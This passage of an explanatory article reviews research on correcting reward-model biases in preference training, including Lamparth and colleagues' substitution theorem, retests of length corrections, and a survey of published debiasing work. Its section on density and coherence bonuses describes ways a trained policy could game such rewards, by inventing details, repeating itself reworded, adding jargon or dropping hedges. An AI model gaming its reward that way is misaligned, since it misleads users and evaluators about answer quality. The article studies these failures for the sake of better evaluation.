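The correlations are among the starting policy's answers. In the last row, that policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had been improving quality by accident, and removing that reward loses the benefit.

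The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 with confidence where the table has −0.5. With the proof's value, confidence falls in those two rows, but the classification stays the same because a change in either direction counts. Some outcomes labelled as substitution therefore involve a second bias that has become weaker, although the name suggests one that has become stronger.

### How far the theorem reaches

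The theorem requires the test answers to differ from those the starting policy would write. If the answers do come from the starting policy and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{R'/\beta}$. But the estimate can be fragile. When $\beta$ is 0.1, one answer that scores 0.8 above the other 999 in a sample gets 75% of the total weight. Lamparth and colleagues accept that the method is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

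The theorem also proves only that such cases exist. A higher score on a fixed benchmark could still make success more likely in practice, without guaranteeing it. However, Lamparth and colleagues cite some evidence that the problem is real, a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

The classification also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues call this assumption fragile, since a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks. It can fail completely for content measures, because an answer's word count and number of claims determine its density (claims per word). A list of features that included all three would make density count as irrelevant by default, so a developer should track only two of them.

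Length poses a different problem because it is partly a sign of useful detail. Lamparth and colleagues classify such features as relevant, so they do not count a shift towards them as substitution. They therefore expect their method to miss some substitutions.

### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the relation between length and reward across many prompts and subtracts it. Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval. When the researchers pooled answers to different prompts, the correction looked excellent, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it often reversed the bias. *One Bias After Another* gives the figures:

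| Reward model | Original | Huang and colleagues' correction | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

The correlations within prompts matter more because choosing the best answer with a reward model and training a policy with GRPO both involve comparing answers to the same prompt. On school maths problems, Huang and colleagues' correction lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%.

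Removing a direction did better on this test, but Fein and Lamparth, who led both papers, were comparing their own method with a rival one. They also built a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from maths. On the maths problems, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the retests. Another 12 reported improvements in the policy's answers but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment. The survey shows that the evidence for these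 corrections is incomplete, but it does not show that they failed.

A newer method comes closer to providing that evidence. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit a reward model's final weights to correct several biases. They choose the edits based on which features most affect the model's scores on a new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a test with misleading style, rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. They also trained two policies from different families with one corrected reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' responses as less unnecessarily verbose and less sycophantic, with about the same quality. It did not rate confidence, so this test could have missed the change that Lamparth and colleagues found.

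*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that correcting several biases at once lowered accuracy on one of the subsets expected to show an improvement, possibly because the corrections interfered with each other.

### What a policy might exploit under a density or coherence bonus

Nobody appears to have run the length-penalty experiment with a density or coherence bonus, so the predictions here are inferences. Suppose a developer adds a bonus for claims per word to a reward model that overvalues length. Padding would pay less, but several other changes would pay more:

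| Version of Answer A | Claims | Words | Claims per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| "I think" added at the start | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |
| "Within nine minutes" added at the end | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| "Yeast eats sugar. It releases carbon dioxide. Gluten traps this." | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

The first change lowers the reward the policy receives when it expresses doubt. A density bonus could therefore make a model overconfident in the same way as a length penalty, especially if the reward model already gives hedged answers lower scores.

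The nine minutes are invented, and they raise the score if the program counts them as a separate claim. Counting only supported claims would remove the incentive to invent details, but the policy could still add true details that don't answer the question, as Chen and colleagues' model did with immigration law. The clipped version is still easy to follow, but in a longer explanation the same style would remove the connections that show why one fact leads to another.

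Jargon could increase for a different reason. It doesn't necessarily raise the number of claims per word, but the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred it far more often than people did. Once padding no longer raises the reward, training may push a policy further toward jargon, which can make answers look substantial.

A coherence bonus would have other side effects. If it rewards similarity between neighbouring sentences, the policy can increase its reward by repeating itself. If the developer then penalises near-identical sentences, the policy can reword the repetition, following "Yeast eats sugar" with "The microbes consume sucrose". A bonus for logical relations could lead the policy to put "therefore" between two facts when the second doesn't follow from the first. Rewarding density as well as coherence should discourage some of these tricks, since repetition lowers the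 number of claims per word, but it would not stop the policy from inventing details or sounding too certain.

### Testing on the trained policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues' remedy is to test a correction on the answers that a policy produces under it. They prove that this is enough to distinguish the outcomes, provided the developer can measure true quality and knows which features are irrelevant. They recommend these steps:

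1. Use the original and corrected rewards either to choose the best of many answers or to train a policy briefly.
2. Compare the resulting answers on quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with any other features the correction might affect.
3. Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families.
4. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the reward scores.
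5. If quality did not improve, try weaker versions of the correction.

The fourth step matters because halving the scale of the reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The policy then stays closer to its starting point, which alone may make its answers shorter. The fifth step helps distinguish a correction that is too strong from one that removes something useful at any strength.

For a density correction, the developer should also track relevance, unsupported claims, jargon and how well the parts of the explanation connect. Choosing the best of 64 answers takes far less compute than training, because both versions of the reward can score the same sample. Training with two starting policies, two versions of the reward and four seeds takes 16 runs, and trying three weaker corrections brings the total to 40. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using two starting policies, but their own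 12-run experiment used only one.

Tracking more features also produces more false alarms. If a developer tests ten independent features at the usual 5% level and none has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. Even when the tests find no change, features that weren't measured may have changed.

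The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues could use TriviaQA because its questions have known answers. To judge an explanation of why dough rises, the developer would need readers who know the subject, or an AI judge already checked against them.
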